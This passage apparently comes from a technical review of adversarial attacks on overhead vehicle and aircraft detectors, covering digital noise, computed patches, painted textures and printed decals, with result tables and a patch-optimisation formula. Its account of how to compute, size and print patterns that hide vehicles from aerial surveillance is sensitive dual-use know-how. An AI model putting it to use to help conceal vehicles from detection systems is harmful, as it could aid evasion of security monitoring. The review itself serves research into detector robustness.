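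The researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector on daytime infrared video. They used full knowledge of that network to compute a single pattern to add to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 grey levels out of 255. They computed the pattern only from vehicles at 1,500 metres, then tested it at the other seven distances.

| Distance (metres) | mAP without the pattern | mAP with the pattern | mAP lost |
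|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The computed pattern lowered mAP from 0.55 to 0.07 on average. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled left it at 0.46. The damage therefore comes mostly from how the values are arranged, as expected if many small effects add up.

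The pattern caused the largest percentage drop in mAP at long range, where it removed 99 to 100 per cent, although the detector's mAP at 4,500 metres was already very low without it. The results show that a pattern computed at one distance also works at others, but they are much weaker evidence that small vehicles are easier to hide.

A separate test of different attack strengths shows that AP can overstate an attack's effect on tracking. With a limit of 4 grey levels, mAP fell from 0.59 to 0.39, but recall was 0.72 with the pattern and 0.70 without it, so a tracker would have received about as many correct detections as before. Recall fell to 0.37 with a limit of 6 grey levels and to 0.04 with a limit of 8. Results vary a good deal between distances, but on average, raising the limit from 4 to 8 turns a nearly harmless attack into one that makes the detector miss nearly every vehicle.

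The patterns also worked on vehicles they were not computed for. Van Lier and colleagues computed new patterns using only an infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV, then tested them on the seven other vehicles. The mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 in infrared at night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. In visible light, which is the closest of the three to what an ordinary aerial camera records, the mAP for one armoured personnel carrier was still 0.41, down from 0.92.

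Patterns transferred poorly from one type of video to another. The daytime infrared pattern lowered mAP by 39 per cent in night-time infrared and 29 per cent in visible light, while the visible-light pattern lowered it by only 7 and 2 per cent in the two kinds of infrared. Each type of video had its own separately trained YOLOv3 network. An attacker who knows the detector design, but not the camera or the training data, may therefore achieve little with this kind of noise.

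It is uncertain how far the results apply to overhead images. The overhead view offers no obvious protection, since Yu and colleagues needed a perturbation of only 2 grey levels to disrupt networks that detect land-cover changes in aerial images. But van Lier and colleagues note that the attack does not apply to moving-object detectors that don't use deep learning, and that its effect on detectors that use several frames is unknown.

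The WAMI chain combines both methods, and a fixed noise pattern could also disturb its subtraction step. When the software aligns earlier frames with the current one, it shifts the pattern in those frames too, so the copies no longer line up. Where one copy adds 8 grey levels and the other subtracts 8, the difference is 16, twice the subtraction threshold that Zhou and Maskell used on full images. The pattern could therefore create candidates on empty ground, and the classification network would have to reject them using input that contains the same noise.

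### Adding false vehicles

An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the detector's confidence at an empty spot. Much of the measured evidence comes from other kinds of images. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) compared several attacks on a Faster R-CNN detector for road images. All of them lowered AP by similar amounts, though the attack that produces false detections lowered it slightly less.

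AP is a poor measure of how such an attack would affect a tracker. False boxes with low confidence hardly change it, and it ignores where the false boxes are. According to the Kalman filter calculations, if the detector misses the car in two consecutive frames, a false detection in the second frame about 15 to 25 pixels from the predicted position makes the tracker lose the car. One false box at that distance therefore matters more than many elsewhere in the image. A more useful test would measure how reliably an attacker can produce a detection at a chosen position in a chosen frame.

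False detections can also be a side effect of an attack that hides objects. In the infrared tests by van Lier and colleagues, precision fell from 0.72 to 0.09 at the limit of 8 grey levels, so most of the boxes that remained were wrong, although the averages do not show how many there were. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that one type of patch in radar images made some objects disappear, lowered the detector's confidence in others and produced numerous false alarms. For visible-light drone images, *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) left open whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park.

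### How a program computes a patch

Adding noise to a whole image requires access to the image data. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) argued that nobody could plausibly make such a subtle change to the real scene, since a satellite image can span more than 11 kilometres. A physical attacker would be limited to changing a few small regions. The paper's experiments used patches against networks that assign one label to a whole satellite image. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies cars under a fixed aerial camera, argues that an attacker who puts patches on car roofs is weaker than in the usual white-box setting, even with knowledge of the network and its defence, because the attacker controls only a small part of the image.

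To compute a patch $p$, a program pastes it into many training images and repeatedly adjusts its pixels. If $M$ marks the pixels that the patch covers and $t$ is a randomly chosen change of view, the altered image is

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot t(p),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The program then looks for the patch with the lowest value of

$$L(p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k o_k(x')\Big]+\alpha L_{\text{rough}}(p)+\beta L_{\text{print}}(p).$$

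Here $o_k$ is the objectness score of box $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and random views. If the highest score in an image falls below the detector's threshold, every other score does too, and the detector reports nothing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of two penalties:

$$L_{\text{rough}}=\sum_{u}\sqrt{h_u^2+v_u^2},\qquad L_{\text{print}}=\sum_{u}\min_{c\in C}|p_u-c|.$$

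Here $p_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ of the patch, and $h_u$ and $v_u$ are its differences from the next pixel across and the next pixel down. The first penalty therefore grows as neighbouring pixels differ more. A camera blurs fine detail, so a pattern that depends on sharp changes from one pixel to the next would lose its effect. The second penalty measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours that a printer can produce.

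The random views are necessary because a pattern computed for one exact view depends on certain pixel values reaching certain filters of the network, and a small rotation or change of size alters all of those values. Czaja and colleagues describe how researchers once dismissed the danger to self-driving cars because many adversarial images made for one viewpoint failed from others. Later work found that a pattern computed over a range of views could work across that range, though such a pattern is usually less effective in any single view than one made for that view alone.

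Objects seen from above can point in any direction, so *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) uses random rotations of the patch through 360 degrees. The finished patches mostly contain circular patterns, which look much the same at any rotation.

### Patches on and beside aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues tried to use adversarial patches to hide aircraft from YOLOv2 in images from DOTA. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the network on 2,200 image tiles and tested them on 850 others. They counted the detector's output on the unaltered images as correct, so AP without a patch is 100 per cent by definition, and aircraft the detector missed in those images are left out of the score.

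Any patch hides part of the aircraft, so the researchers also tested random-noise patches of the same size in the same place. The areas below are shares of the aircraft's bounding box.

| Patch | Area | AP with random noise | AP with the computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, next to the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

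Nearly half of the large patch's effect comes from covering the aircraft. The small patch is better evidence of an adversarial effect, because random noise of that size does very little. Splitting the small patch into two pieces with about the same total area did not make it more effective, and muted colours made it much weaker.

The patch is also less effective when it appears at a size other than the one it was made for. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it lowered AP by 23.6 points compared with random noise, whereas the patch made for that size lowered it by 56.2. An attacker who misjudges the camera's height could lose more than half of the effect.

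At these proportions, a patch on a car in wide-area imagery covers very few pixels. In a box ten pixels wide, a patch a fifth as wide is two pixels across, and one a tenth as wide is a single pixel, which cannot hold any pattern, circular or otherwise.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) computed patches on ten detectors, tested each patch on all ten, and found YOLOv2 unusually easy to attack. They trained the detectors on DOTA and computed the patches on RSOD, another collection of aerial images, with aircraft as the targets. One of the detectors is built on Swin Transformer, which uses transformer layers in place of convolution.

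The table gives AP for seven of the detectors, with the result on clean images set at 100 per cent. "Own" patches are white-box attacks. "Others" is the average for the nine transfer attacks, which use patches computed on the other detectors.

| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Own patch, on | Others, on | Own patch, beside | Others, beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94 | 6 | 26 | 21 | 53 |
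| YOLOv3 | 95 | 59 | 72 | 65 | 68 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 95 | 84 | 80 | 39 | 56 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 97 | 74 | 81 | 63 | 68 |
| SSD | 76 | 25 | 38 | 45 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81 | 33 | 47 | 30 | 41 |
| Swin Transformer | 89 | 74 | 83 | 58 | 63 |

The abstract reports drops in average precision (AP) of up to 87.86 points for white-box attacks and 85.48 for transfer attacks, both with YOLOv2. A patch on the aircraft lowered AP by 23 points more than random noise did for the largest YOLOv5 network, and by 15 points more for Swin Transformer. Patches computed on other detectors lowered Swin Transformer's AP by only about 6 points more than random noise did.

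How well a patch transfers depends on both the detector it was computed on and the detector it attacks. Patches from the other YOLO versions lowered YOLOv2's score almost as much as its own patch did, except for the one from the smallest YOLOv5 network. The patch computed on Swin Transformer hardly affected the YOLOv5 networks, yet it reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 30 per cent, slightly lower than Faster R-CNN's own patch did. Lian and colleagues also noticed that similar detectors produce patches that look alike, and that detectors which resist white-box attacks tend to resist transferred patches too.

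Against the smallest YOLOv5 network, patches optimized on other detectors were on average stronger than patches optimized on the network itself. A white-box attacker could in principle use any of those other patches, so a white-box attack should be at least as strong, and the optimization had evidently reached a poor solution. A detector's score under attack therefore measures its resistance only to the patches that were found, and a better search might lower the score further.

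The choice of objective had a smaller effect. Lian and colleagues lowered the average objectness score of all detected boxes, so that every box contributes to each adjustment of the patch. For most detectors, this gave stronger white-box patches than an earlier method that lowers only the highest score, usually by 2 to 4 points and by 14 for Faster R-CNN.

Lian and colleagues found that patches beside the aircraft did more damage to the newer detectors than patches on top, whereas Adhikari and colleagues had found patches beside the aircraft much weaker. The two studies are hard to compare because Lian and colleagues do not give the area of their patches. They also did not test random noise beside the aircraft, so some of the damage may come from the presence of a conspicuous square rather than from its adversarial pattern.

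The detectors in these comparisons date from about 2016 to 2021, so the scores are mainly of historical interest and do not apply directly to newer detectors such as DINO. The topic is still fairly new, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detection a "relatively underexplored attack surface".

### Changing only the surroundings

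A detector also uses the area around an object. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed patches for an aircraft to stand on. Their program masks out the aircraft's shape and adjusts only the pixels around it, so the patch can be as large as the aircraft without covering any of it.

In their test on stored images, the program instead pasted the complete patch, with its own picture of an aircraft in the middle, beside the real aircraft. With white-box patches, AP was 63 per cent for YOLOv2, 68 for the largest YOLOv5 network and 60 for Swin Transformer. For most detectors, these patches were less effective than the earlier patches beside aircraft, which had reduced YOLOv2's AP to 21 per cent. The new patches reduced AP more than the earlier ones only for Faster R-CNN, to 29 per cent, and SSD, to 40.

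In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) replaced the whole background and left every labelled object untouched. They tested 19 detectors, but on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset rather than aerial images. For the largest YOLOv5 network, mAP was 0.69 on the original photographs, 0.59 with random noise as the background and 0.26 with a background computed for that network. With backgrounds computed for the other 18 detectors, its mAP was between 0.48 and 0.57.

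The white-box result shows that changing only the surroundings can hide many objects. The transfer results are less impressive than the paper suggests, because replacing the background with random noise alone accounts for about half or more of the loss. Most of the objects still detected were in front of or among other objects, such as a telephone held by a person, so the program could not alter their immediate surroundings.

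A car in dense traffic is in a similar position, since other cars make up much of its surroundings. The surroundings could matter more on an open road, especially for a tiny vehicle that covers few pixels. But a moving car leaves any prepared piece of ground within seconds, so the method suits parked aircraft better than moving traffic.

### Patches that hide vehicles but are easy to find

Van Etten used VisDrone, a collection of drone images taken from widely varying heights and angles. Half of the labelled objects in its training images are smaller than 34 pixels. He trained a detector from the YOLO family on cars, vans, trucks and buses, then used full knowledge of the detector to compute 24 patches. The patches covered 12 to 30 per cent of a vehicle's area and ranged from nearly transparent to opaque.

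Without patches, the detector's F1, averaged over the four classes, was 0.55. With patches it averaged 0.38, and the most effective patch lowered it to 0.25. Adhikari and colleagues had achieved a larger effect against YOLOv2 with patches a tenth of the size. Varying angles and sizes probably make the attack harder, though the detectors also differ.

Some of that loss would not matter to a tracker. Van Etten counted a detection as correct only if the class was right, and several of his patches were meant to make the detector confuse classes, for instance by reporting a car as a truck. The tracker would still receive the vehicle's position. He also did not compare his patches with random ones of the same size and opacity, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from covering the vehicle.

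He mainly wanted to know whether the patches themselves reveal the vehicle. In a first test, he pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a second network to find them, which it did with an F1 of 0.999. He then trained a patch detector on ten of his 24 new patches and tested it on all of them. The average F1 was 0.68, so the patches were about 24 per cent easier to detect than the original vehicles. The detector was not much better at finding the ten patches it had trained on than most of the other 14.

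Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were themselves easier to detect. The loss in vehicle detection had a correlation of 0.83 with patch size and 0.76 with opacity. A patch faint enough to escape the patch detector loses most of its ability to hide vehicles.

Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. One reduced vehicle detection to 0.25, the lowest value of all, and the patch detector found it with an F1 of only 0.13. Van Etten suspects that these two looked too different from the ten patches in the training set. If so, adding similar patches to the training set might help the detector find them, but it could still miss patches in another unfamiliar style.

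### Painted and reshaped vehicles

Paint or vinyl film could cover a whole vehicle, whereas a patch covers only one area. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) placed computer-generated cars on real overhead images at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, which makes a car roughly 35 pixels long. They computed each texture against three detectors together (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5) and then tested it on each one separately, so these are white-box results.

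The researchers then restricted the textures to make them easier to apply to a real car. One restriction limits the pattern to squares of about 15 centimetres, and another keeps it off the windows. Two more limit the pattern to five colours, which the program either chooses freely or takes from a fixed set based on the surroundings.

The success rate below is the percentage of originally detected vehicles that the detector misses after the change, minus the share that it newly detects. One renderer produced the images used to compute the textures and the first set of test images. A second, more realistic renderer produced another test set.

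| Texture | Success, first renderer | Success, second renderer |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Squares of 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Clear windows | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Five colours, freely chosen | 92.6% | 74.7% |
| Five fixed colours | 37.2% | 56.0% |
| Squares, clear windows and fixed colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random pattern, no restrictions | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Random squares in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

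Limiting the texture to squares barely weakened the attack, because the camera could hardly have resolved finer detail. Leaving the windows clear weakened it by 20 to 26 points. In the first renderer, fixing the colours weakened the attack most, which fits Adhikari and colleagues' finding that muted colours make a patch less effective. With all three restrictions, the texture hid hardly any cars in that renderer.

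Making the texture practical weakened the attack much less in the second renderer. The fully restricted texture reached 44.6 per cent, only 25 points below the unrestricted one, compared with a gap of 83 points in the first renderer. But random textures also hid more cars in the second renderer, so the computed arrangement of the squares accounts for only about 24 of those 44.6 points. How much effectiveness a texture loses when it is made practical therefore depends heavily on how the images are produced, and neither set of images came from a real camera.

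Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also changed the cars' shape by attaching material to the outside. With ordinary paint, the version they judged the best compromise allowed additions of up to 40 per cent of the car's width and succeeded in 79 per cent of cases in the second renderer. When they also added a texture of squares in fixed colours, they could halve the size limit and still succeed in 78 per cent of cases. Cars altered this way would look very odd to a person.

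The detectors in this study may be easier to deceive than those an operator would use. The researchers trained them on rendered images, and their AP on real images was only about 50 to 63 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for detectors trained on real images. In wide-area video, the texture's colours would also blend together, because a pixel half a metre wide averages about eleven of the 15-centimetre squares.

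### What stored images leave out

A pasted patch has sharp edges and exact colours. Czaja and colleagues assumed that every pixel belongs entirely to the patch or to the scene. That is reasonable for a patch fifty pixels across, where only a thin border mixes the two. If a patch is two pixels across, nearly every pixel mixes patch and scene unless the patch lines up with the pixel grid, and the mixture changes as the car moves. Random views can include blur and changes of light, but only in forms the programmer has thought of.

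Tests on single images also don't measure how long a vehicle stays hidden, which determines whether a tracker loses it. If a patch lowers the chance of detection to 40 per cent and each frame is independent of the others, the detector will miss the vehicle in three given frames in a row with a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22 per cent. Another patch with the same overall detection rate might work in every frame while the car drives north and fail when it turns east. The tracker would then get no detections for a whole street, followed by detections in every frame. Both patches could have the same AP on a collection of still images such as DOTA.

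The patch experiments on DOTA and VisDrone also do not test background subtraction. A patch that makes a single-image detector miss a car does not hide the car's motion, and a high-contrast pattern may even make the car easier to distinguish from the road.

Finally, a test on stored images can rank attacks in the wrong order. The patches from *CBA* were mostly weaker than earlier patches when the program pasted both sets beside aircraft in existing images. When Lian and colleagues printed both sets and placed model aircraft on top, the *CBA* patches were far more effective against almost every detector.

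## Printed patches photographed from the air

Printing, sunlight, distance and the camera lens all change how a patch looks to the detector. To measure how well the patch still works, researchers print it, put it in a real scene, film it and run the detector on the video. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, sharply lowered a detector's confidence in several cars this way, in a side street and a car park. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tried something similar in the California desert and could not find one video frame in which their patches worked as intended. In the physical part of *CBA*, Lian and colleagues placed model aircraft on printed backgrounds, which hid most of the aircraft from the detector.

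| | Side street | Car park | Desert | Model aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Balcony, 40 m up | Drone at 60 m | Drone, mostly at 122 m | No drone or aircraft |
| Targets | 2 cars | 3 cars | 1 Jeep | 18 models at 1:400 |
| Detectors | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | 4 Faster R-CNN networks | 20 detectors |
| Images | 4,699 frames with patches, 526 without | 1,084 with, 1,042 without | 22 videos | All 18 models for each pairing of patch and detector |
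| Conditions | Sun and shade, parked and moving | Sun or shade, parked | Bright sun, dust, trees, moving | Several angles and kinds of light |
| Measure | Share of the objectness score that remains | Same | Frames in which the patch worked | Average confidence |
| Result | 0.20–0.34 with roof patches, 0.43–0.75 with patches around the car | 0.21–0.75 with roof patches | None | 0–0.44 with backgrounds computed for the same detector, up to about 0.9 with those computed for others, 0.71–1.00 without patches |

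A later section covers another printed-patch test, from 2026, together with the defence it involved.

### Patches on and around cars

Du and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on COWC, a collection of overhead images of cars at 15 centimetres per pixel. They then photographed the side street and the car park and computed their patches on those photographs with full knowledge of the detector, so the attack was fitted to both the detector and the locations.

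The researchers tried two designs. One was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres for the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, which lay on the ground along three sides of the car. A driver could park inside the strips without altering the car. The car park was too crowded for strips, so they used them only in the side street.

In stored images, a program can score the same car with and without a patch. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the average share of the score that the patch removes:

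$$\text{AORR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the objectness score of car $i$ without the patch and $\tilde{s}_i$ its score with the patch. Outdoors, nobody can film the same instant twice. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore compares the average score of one car over $a$ frames with the patch to its average over $b$ other frames without it:

$$\text{OSR}=\frac{\frac{1}{a}\sum_{f=1}^{a}\tilde{s}_f}{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{g=1}^{b}s_g}.$$

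A strong attack has a high AORR but a low OSR. Subtracting the AORR from 1 gives the share of the score that remains, which is only roughly comparable to the OSR because the AORR averages over many cars and the OSR describes one.

| Patch | Random pattern, stored images | Computed pattern, stored images | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
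| Around the car, side street | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Roof, car park | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

In the side street, the printed roof patch worked about as well as it had digitally. The strips lost much of their effect when printed, and on the white car they did little more than random strips had done in stored images.

The car park results are harder to interpret. In stored images, a random pattern cut the score to about half by covering part of the roof. The printed patch left 0.51 of the score on the grey car and 0.75 on the white one, so covering alone could explain both results. Printing a random patch would have settled the question, but Du and colleagues did not do so. The patch worked more clearly on the blue car, leaving 0.21 of the score, although that car's score was already lower before the attack.

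Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated roof decals and compared each with a control of the same size. On four detectors, the computed decal's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than the control's. Most of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof.

### Why the best patch on screen was not the best outdoors

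*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee, reports as its main finding that strips around the car worked better than roof patches in stored images but worse in real ones. In stored images, the strips removed 85.51 per cent of the objectness score on average, and roof patches removed 72.59 per cent. Strips on only two sides of the car removed 67.43 per cent. In real images, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack, roof patches had ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 in the side street, while the strips had ratios of 0.429 and 0.748.

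Only the paper's stored-image results are new. It credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the values and frame totals match theirs. The reversal is therefore based on two parked cars in one street, with one result per car for the strips. Shrestha and colleagues cite the 2021 trial as a case where the attack carried over to the real world and the 2026 paper as evidence of a large gap, but both used the same videos.

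Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned because it moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact placement, shadows and the camera's angle. The width of the strips may also matter. The detector's training images have a resolution of 15 centimetres per pixel, so a 20-centimetre strip is little more than one pixel wide, and a small shift mixes its colours with the asphalt.

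Tests on model aircraft provide some independent support. In stored images, an earlier type of patch placed beside the aircraft had lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision to 30 per cent. When Lian and colleagues printed the patch and put it beside the models, the detector's average confidence was still 0.97, compared with 1.00 without a patch. A printed patch on top of the aircraft retained more of its effect, lowering confidence to 0.50. Average precision and confidence are different measures, but the patch beside the aircraft clearly lost almost all of its effect when printed.

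However, the same trial shows that changing only the surroundings can work in the physical world. The *CBA* backgrounds lie under the aircraft and touch its outline on every side. With a background computed for the detector under test, average confidence fell to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN, 0.02 for Swin Transformer and zero for YOLOv2, counting any detection with a confidence below 0.2 as zero. Lian and colleagues also printed the older pattern at the same size and in the same position, and it had little effect, so a large colourful sheet under the aircraft does not by itself explain the result.

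These backgrounds also worked, to varying degrees, on detectors they were not computed for. One computed on the smallest YOLOv5 network lowered the average confidence of most other detectors to about 0.2 or less, but that of a medium-sized YOLOv5 network only to 0.39. One computed on YOLOv2 barely affected YOLOv3, whose average confidence was still 0.88.

The same backgrounds had seemed less effective in stored images, probably because the program pasted them beside the aircraft instead of underneath. The trial's main weakness is its scale. A 1:400 model needs only a small sheet of paper, but a real airliner forty metres long would need a printed surface at least that long. The trial also did not reproduce the effect of the air between a high camera and the ground, and it did not include vehicles.

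### Simulated weather

Du and colleagues added artificial rain, fog, snow and brightness changes while computing the patch to make it more robust, as did Woo and Lee. This made the patches weaker, as measured by the AORR. In Woo and Lee's tests, it fell from 72.59 to 53.76 per cent for roof patches and from 85.51 to 79.37 per cent for strips. Patches computed without weather effects were stronger even on test images that contained artificial weather. Woo and Lee suggest that the varied effects pull the pattern in conflicting directions or partly hide it during optimisation.

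The mAP figures in the same table contradict this conclusion. The detector's mAP fell from 56.22 per cent without patches to 5.98 per cent with the ordinary roof patch and 4.10 per cent with the one computed with simulated weather. Strips reduced it to 7.46 per cent when computed without weather and 4.93 per cent when computed with it. By this measure, simulated weather made both attacks more effective, and roof patches already worked slightly better than strips in stored images, so there was no reversal to explain.

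The measures can disagree because the AORR reflects any fall in a car's score, while the mAP depends on whether the car still ranks above the false detections and whether its box is in the right place. Du and colleagues found that simulating weather did not help by either measure. Neither paper establishes how the patches perform in real rain or fog, because nobody printed the ones computed with simulated weather.

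### What is lost between screen and scene

The number of pixels a patch covers limits the effect it can have. A roof patch 1.2 metres wide is about 21 pixels across if each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, 8 at 15 centimetres and 4 at 30 centimetres. In wide-area imagery at half a metre per pixel, it is between two and three pixels across.

Shrestha and colleagues used a pattern with 256 elements across two metres, imaged at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. Each pixel is therefore as wide as $256\times0.056/2\approx7.2$ pattern elements, and the sensor records only the average colour of the elements within it. The researchers blurred the pattern by the appropriate amount while computing it, so that the program could not rely on detail too fine for the camera to record.

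Too little smoothness can weaken a patch even when it is pasted into images digitally rather than photographed. When Woo and Lee removed the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, the strips' AORR was only 33 per cent. It was 81 per cent with a moderate penalty and 47 per cent with a very strong one, which turned the strips almost a single colour. The program shrinks the pattern to fit the image, which probably averages away fine detail much as a distant camera does.

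Limiting a patch to printable colours can strengthen or weaken an attack, depending on the network. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, made a patch using only the colours the printer had produced, and compared it with one made from an evenly spaced set of screen colours. The printable colours made the attack stronger on three of the six networks that label every pixel of an image, but weaker on two of the four detectors, which draw boxes instead.

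The choice of hues seems to matter more than their number or intensity. Colour sets with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation, but different hues, gave success rates between 3.5 and 13.6 percentage points above the control. The earlier finding that muted colours weaken a patch may therefore depend on which colours the researchers removed.

Sunlight had no consistent effect in the side street. The roof patch left the parked grey car with 0.251 of its score in sun and 0.255 in shade, and the white car with 0.285 in sun and 0.197 in shade. In the car park, the only car in the shade was also the only blue one, so the strong result there could come from the light, the car or its position.

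Motion blur depends on exposure time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 3 centimetres in 1/500 of a second, which hardly matters at 15 centimetres per pixel. In 1/60 of a second, a plausible exposure at dusk, it moves 23 centimetres and smears the pattern across more than one pixel.

The camera's angle changes the patch's apparent shape. A flat roof patch keeps its proportions when seen from directly above, but at 45 degrees from the vertical it appears only 71 per cent as long in one direction. The patch also rotates in the image as the car changes heading. Du and colleagues allowed for rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, which suits cars on a straight street but not a car turning a corner.

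### Why the desert patches failed

Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, among cabins, trees and loose dirt. They fixed patches 1.2 metres square to its roof and laid others on the ground along its route. All four of their Faster R-CNN networks were pretrained on everyday photographs, and three were trained further on satellite images, aerial images or photographs from a low-flying drone.

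Du and colleagues designed the side-street patches to lower the objectness score so that the car would disappear from the detector's output. The desert patches were designed to raise the detector's overall loss. In stored images, they mainly produced false boxes inside the patch and sometimes suppressed detections of real objects elsewhere. Hartnett and colleagues point out that such a patch makes little sense on the roof of the vehicle it is meant to hide, since it replaces one detection with several. They put it there so that they could film it against many backgrounds.

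The stored-image results show that a patch can sharply lower mAP without hiding most vehicles. For the network trained on drone photographs, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found nearly as many vehicles but also produced many false boxes, so even a perfect print might not have hidden the Jeep from this network.

After the failure, the researchers photographed the printed patches from close up with a phone. The detector reported many false objects inside them, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images also worked, so the scenery alone was not the cause. But in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the patches produced no false detections. Size and lighting remained likely causes.

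There is strong evidence that size matters. The smaller digital patch was 160 pixels wide, which is 48 metres on the ground in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, or about forty times the width of the print. In the example that Hartnett and colleagues show, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect completely. A drone climbing from 100 to 112 metres produces the same reduction.

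They computed one patch while randomly varying its size between half and double the original, and it did no better. This is weak evidence against the size explanation, because that range is far smaller than a factor of forty. Du and colleagues, by contrast, pasted their patches into the training images at roughly the size of the print.

Some other explanations for the disagreement are less convincing:

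- **Motion.** In the side street, the roof patch left 0.343 of the grey car's score when it was moving, compared with about 0.25 when it was parked. The white car's 0.286 in motion was almost the same as when it was parked in the sun. Movement alone does not stop a patch from working.
- **The type of detector.** In the stored-image tests on aircraft, Faster R-CNN was easier to attack than YOLOv3, so its use in the desert does not explain the failure by itself.
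- **The measure.** An average score registers partial effects that a search for failed frames overlooks. If the white car in the car park started at a score of 0.9, the patch left it at about 0.67, which most systems would still report. In the side street, however, even the weakest roof-patch result would bring a score of 0.9 down to 0.31, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car.

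The available data don't show how much each of the remaining differences between the side-street and desert tests affected the results. The side-street patches aimed to hide the car, were made from photographs of the same street and allowed for changes in rotation, brightness and contrast. Most of the desert patches had none of these advantages, and the drone usually flew two to three times as high. A trial that changed one condition at a time could separate these effects. The desert result is good evidence that a patch computed at the wrong size fails, but weaker evidence that patches fail against overhead detectors in general.

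In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues give a less absolute account of what is evidently the same trial. They write that the patches did disturb the detectors up to a height of about 30 metres. In their example, the detector drew boxes around two separate objects instead of one Jeep. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers did not count a split detection like this as a patch working as intended. For a tracker, a split detection is a small error, since at least one of the boxes will usually be within a few metres of the vehicle's centre.

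The 2026 trial by Shrestha and colleagues also leaves the disagreement unresolved. Their printed decals had no detectable effect, and they calculated that the true success rate was probably below 13.3 per cent. But the success rate in simulation was 12.1 per cent, so the decals may have failed completely or worked as well as they did in simulation.

### How long a moving vehicle stays hidden

A tracker loses a vehicle because of a run of missed detections, and none of these trials reports how long such runs were for a moving car. Du and colleagues came closest, filming moving cars at 25 frames a second and following each one through the video with an annotation tool, but they give only averages for those cars. They plot the score frame by frame only for the car park, where all three cars were stationary.

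The same average score can come from very different detection results. Suppose a patch lowers a car's average score from 0.9 to 0.3, an OSR of 0.33. If the score is 0.3 in every frame, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 never reports the car. If it is instead 0.9 in every third frame and zero in between, the tracker still receives about eight correct detections a second.

Du and colleagues also calculated the share of frames in which the detector found the car, relative to the share without a patch. This measure is more relevant to tracking, but it doesn't show whether the misses were consecutive. Three missed frames in wide-area video leave a gap of 2.4 seconds. At 25 frames a second, a gap that long would require 60 misses in a row. The researchers released their data, so others could measure the runs of misses without repeating the trial.

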